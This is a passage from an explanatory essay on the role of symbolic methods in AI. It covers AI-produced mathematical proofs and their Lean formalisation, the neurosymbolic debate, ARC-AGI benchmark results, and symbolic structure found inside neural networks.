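At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems. Both problems have known solutions, so undecidability does not explain this failure, just as it did not explain Vampire's.

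### Proofs found in ordinary language

A year later, an OpenAI language model did even better at the olympiad without a proof checker. It reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, which people then graded. According to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, the model used no tools or code, including Lean.

OpenAI's biggest release of mathematics also put discovery first and formal checking second. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, presents results from an internal OpenAI model with Lean versions of many of the proofs, and OpenAI promises to release more as it obtains them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted. OpenAI says 63% of the 372 are full solutions.

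Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. By either figure, most of the results had no Lean proof when OpenAI released them. A system like AlphaProof could not have delivered those results, because it outputs proofs only in Lean.

If a proof has no Lean version, readers have to rely on the model or check the argument themselves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release, quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

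Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991 to express the idea that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the model proved the conjecture on 18 October and OpenAI completed a Lean version the next day. The key to the proof is a new auxiliary differential equation. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in every dimension. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

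The same announcement included a result that bears directly on symbolic reasoning. OpenAI's system disproved the exponential time hypothesis, again with a Lean proof. The hypothesis states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for SAT on formulas whose clauses have at most three parts needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of statements in the formula. The disproof means that for every c above zero, however small, some algorithm does better. These algorithms may still be too slow to use, and 杨's report predicts that practical gains will take much more research.

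Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis. Many beliefs about intractability depend on similar conjectures, so a discovery can overturn them. The undecidability of first-order logic, however, is a theorem, so no faster algorithm can change it.

Turning an existing proof into Lean has become much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in the summer of 2026, in about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Meta claimed in a paper in May that it had formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors.

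In these cases, the symbolic part did more to verify results than to discover them. It matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to referee, like that of the Riemann hypothesis. But it may have contributed more to discovery than it appears. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot tell how much formal checking went into the search or the training. A model that can formalise its own arguments can also use Lean to find its mistakes while it works, as AlphaProof does.

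### The dispute over neurosymbolic AI

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Scientific American reports that the vast majority said no, and that most thought a large amount of symbolic AI would be necessary. In the same survey, 76% of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, though someone who holds that view could still expect a new kind of neural network to produce it. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some members' views.

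Belle and Marcus argue that the majority is right. In their view, neural networks need too much data, struggle in situations unlike their training, and cannot guarantee that their output obeys a rule, because they only calculate probabilities. They think neurosymbolic systems are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

Jiayuan Mao's work on robots supports the claim that symbolic methods can reduce the amount of training data a system needs. In Mao's system, a neural network recognises the objects in a scene, and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Mao, a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. The combined system needs only a tenth as many, and with 7,000 examples it reaches 92%. The test favours symbolic methods because a programmer can define "behind" in advance.

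Belle and Marcus also cite evidence that language models reason unreliably about mathematics, but newer results have weakened that part of their case. A model without tools has won gold at a mathematics olympiad, and later models have proved theorems that people could not. The point about guarantees remains stronger, as the withdrawn proofs show.

Richard Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that his "bitter lesson" still applied, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This is a good objection to Cyc but a weaker one to Lean, whose rules are the same for every branch of mathematics and contain no advice about how to find a proof. Similarly, the best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves, and would gain nothing from learning how a bishop moves from data.

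Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual technical reason is that training changes each connection strength slightly, in whichever direction improves the output, while a logical rule either applies or does not. A slight change usually makes no difference to whether the rule applies, so it does not show which direction would improve the output.

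Logic tensor networks avoid this problem by letting a statement have any degree of truth between 0 and 1, although they lose some of the precision of ordinary logic. AlphaProof avoids it by keeping Lean outside the network, which learns by trial and error from the proofs Lean accepts. LeCun's objection is therefore a reason to be careful about how to connect the two parts, but it does not rule out connecting them.

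Marcus presents the disagreement as a philosophical battle that he is now winning. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the argument a distraction and uses whatever makes her robots better.

### Does tool use count?

If a language model that runs Python code counts as neurosymbolic, so do many ordinary chatbots, and Marcus is right partly because of how the term is defined. Belle and Marcus, who accept such systems as neurosymbolic, complain that developers do not always acknowledge the symbolic part, so people credit the network with reasoning it did not do alone. How much the tool contributes matters more than the label, and comparing the same network with and without the tool gives some idea of that contribution.

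ARC-AGI-3, a test from March 2026, allows a comparison of this kind. It consists of small video games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people who are playing for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a system that has a language model proceed as follows:

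1. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes the rules that it suspects as a program.
3. It compares the program's predictions with what has happened in the game so far, and corrects the program.
4. It plans its moves by running the program, and revises both when the game turns out differently.

On the public games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, using the same model weights. Some of the gain may come from other features of the system, which replays a game with more computation if the first score is below 80 and keeps the better result. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss the program's contribution.

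By September, a stronger model with better memory did not need the explicit rules that had helped the older model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unpublished games when it could keep notes, and 99.9% when the test also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Neither set-up requires the model to write a program.

Neural networks sometimes use symbolic methods without being prompted to. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections during ARC Prize's tests, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

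Programs and written rules are also useful when computing power is short. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using a single graphics processor and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game with short series of moves, then store confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. These files amount to a small knowledge base like the one in McCarthy's advice taker, except that the network writes it. This removes the need to enter knowledge by hand, which held back expert systems and Cyc, at least for a subject as small as one game.

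### Symbolic structure inside neural networks

The strongest networks may succeed without symbolic tools partly because they have learned something similar internally. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for symbolic structure in the vectors (lists of numbers) that a network uses to represent its input.

If a sentence is represented by the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same representation, because the order of addition makes no difference. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, solve this problem by pairing each word with its role in the sentence. The method multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector to produce a grid, then adds up the grids for the whole sentence.

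Suppose that "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), the role of subject is (1, 0) and the role of object is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes this grid:

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 |

"Dogs chase cats" has the ones in the other two corners, whereas adding the word vectors gives (1, 1) for both sentences. In general, the representation is W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where fᵢ is the vector of a word, rᵢ is the vector of its role and ⊗ is the multiplication that gives the grid. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so somebody reading the network's numbers would not see the pattern.

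McCoy and colleagues trained a model with exactly this form to imitate a network's vectors. When they replaced the network's own vectors with the imitations, its output changed little, if at all. This held for small networks that reversed lists of letters and for seven large language models. The researchers also edited the vectors. After a network read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" to the other role, and the network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The method also worked for combinations absent from its training data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when the training sentences had used the word only in other roles.

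This is good evidence that networks store some information in a structured form and use it. It does not show that they are symbolic AI, because the experiments concern how networks represent their input rather than the rules by which they process it. McCoy and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour. Sutton could accept this and add that the networks learned the structure from data without anyone building it in.

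### Symbols as an interface for people

Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects symbols to matter less inside AI systems and more between these systems and people. Sun's example is a traffic light, which reduces a busy junction to one of three states. Human drivers need it because they cannot keep track of every vehicle. Self-driving cars that could do so would not need the light, but pedestrians would still need a signal, and regulators would still need rules that people can read.

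The example rests on a general claim that explicit reasoning makes up for what a simplified model of the world leaves out. Sun argues that less explicit reasoning is necessary as computers become able to learn richer models. People's memory and attention do not improve in the same way, so people will still need specifications, laws and proofs they can understand.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit this view in one respect, since networks found arguments in ordinary language and Lean gave people a reason to trust them. But the same results show a limit to the claim about richer models. The statement that n² + n is always even covers infinitely many numbers, so no set of observed cases can include them all. A general proof has to come from reasoning, whether in Lean or in a network's own text. Sun's account is more convincing for driving and translation, where a system mostly needs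 to know a great deal about its immediate situation.

### A purely symbolic engine

A few researchers still test how far symbolic AI can go without any neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses ARC-AGI-2 as the test. Each task shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule, so programmers cannot write the rules into a system beforehand. Most people can solve most of the tasks, typically in a few minutes.

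Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If every red square drops to the bottom, for example, "move red squares down" is much shorter than a list of all the squares in the new grid, and it works on grids AlexNot has not seen. The system changes and recombines candidate programs, keeping those that best balance accuracy and simplicity. Hand-written pattern detectors for ideas such as movement and counting guide the search.

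AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger also improved on NVARC, the purely neural winner of the 2025 contest, by combining it with AlexNot. NVARC had scored 24.03% on the contest's private tasks, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, although the two figures may not cover the same tasks.

Neural systems have since moved far ahead. The table's figures for the two large commercial models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the score of the contest winner, Fields Model, comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Frieder's system uses a language model that writes and tests programs.

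| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | public set |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | contest leaderboard |
| Frieder's system | 87.22% | contest leaderboard |
| Fields Model | 91.25% | private contest set |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | semi-private set |
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | semi-private set |

The sets differ, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between AlexNot and the others is not small. AlexNot's advantage is its price. LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $0.98 per task, about 28,000 times as much. Case and Danger offer their system as proof that symbolic reasoning can solve some unfamiliar problems cheaply and readably, but they say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

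The halting problem limits AlexNot's general approach, as it limits AIXI. If a programming language allows endless loops, no algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, because a shorter candidate may still be running. But AlexNot only has to find a good program within 30 seconds, not prove that it is the shortest, so the halting problem doesn't explain its failures on nearly 87% of the tasks. People and neural systems find most of the rules, so a good search could find them too. AlexNot failed because its search or its stock of built-in ideas was not good enough.

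### The reasons each side gives

Undecidability plays almost no part in this dispute. Belle and Marcus name three difficulties in McCarthy's logical programme: nobody can write down everything that matters about a subject, few general statements hold without exception, and a machine that deals with the world must find patterns in images and other sensory data, which logic handles poorly. According to Sun, symbolic methods dominated earlier because computing power was scarce, and declined because it grew. Sutton objects to the manual work these methods require, and LeCun to their poor fit with training.

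Specialists may leave out a theorem because they take it for granted, so its absence from their arguments is only modest evidence that it does not matter. The arguments that do mention undecidability are more informative, because they use it on opposing sides. *CoreThink* cites it against symbolic logic, while Saba uses the halting problem against neural networks.
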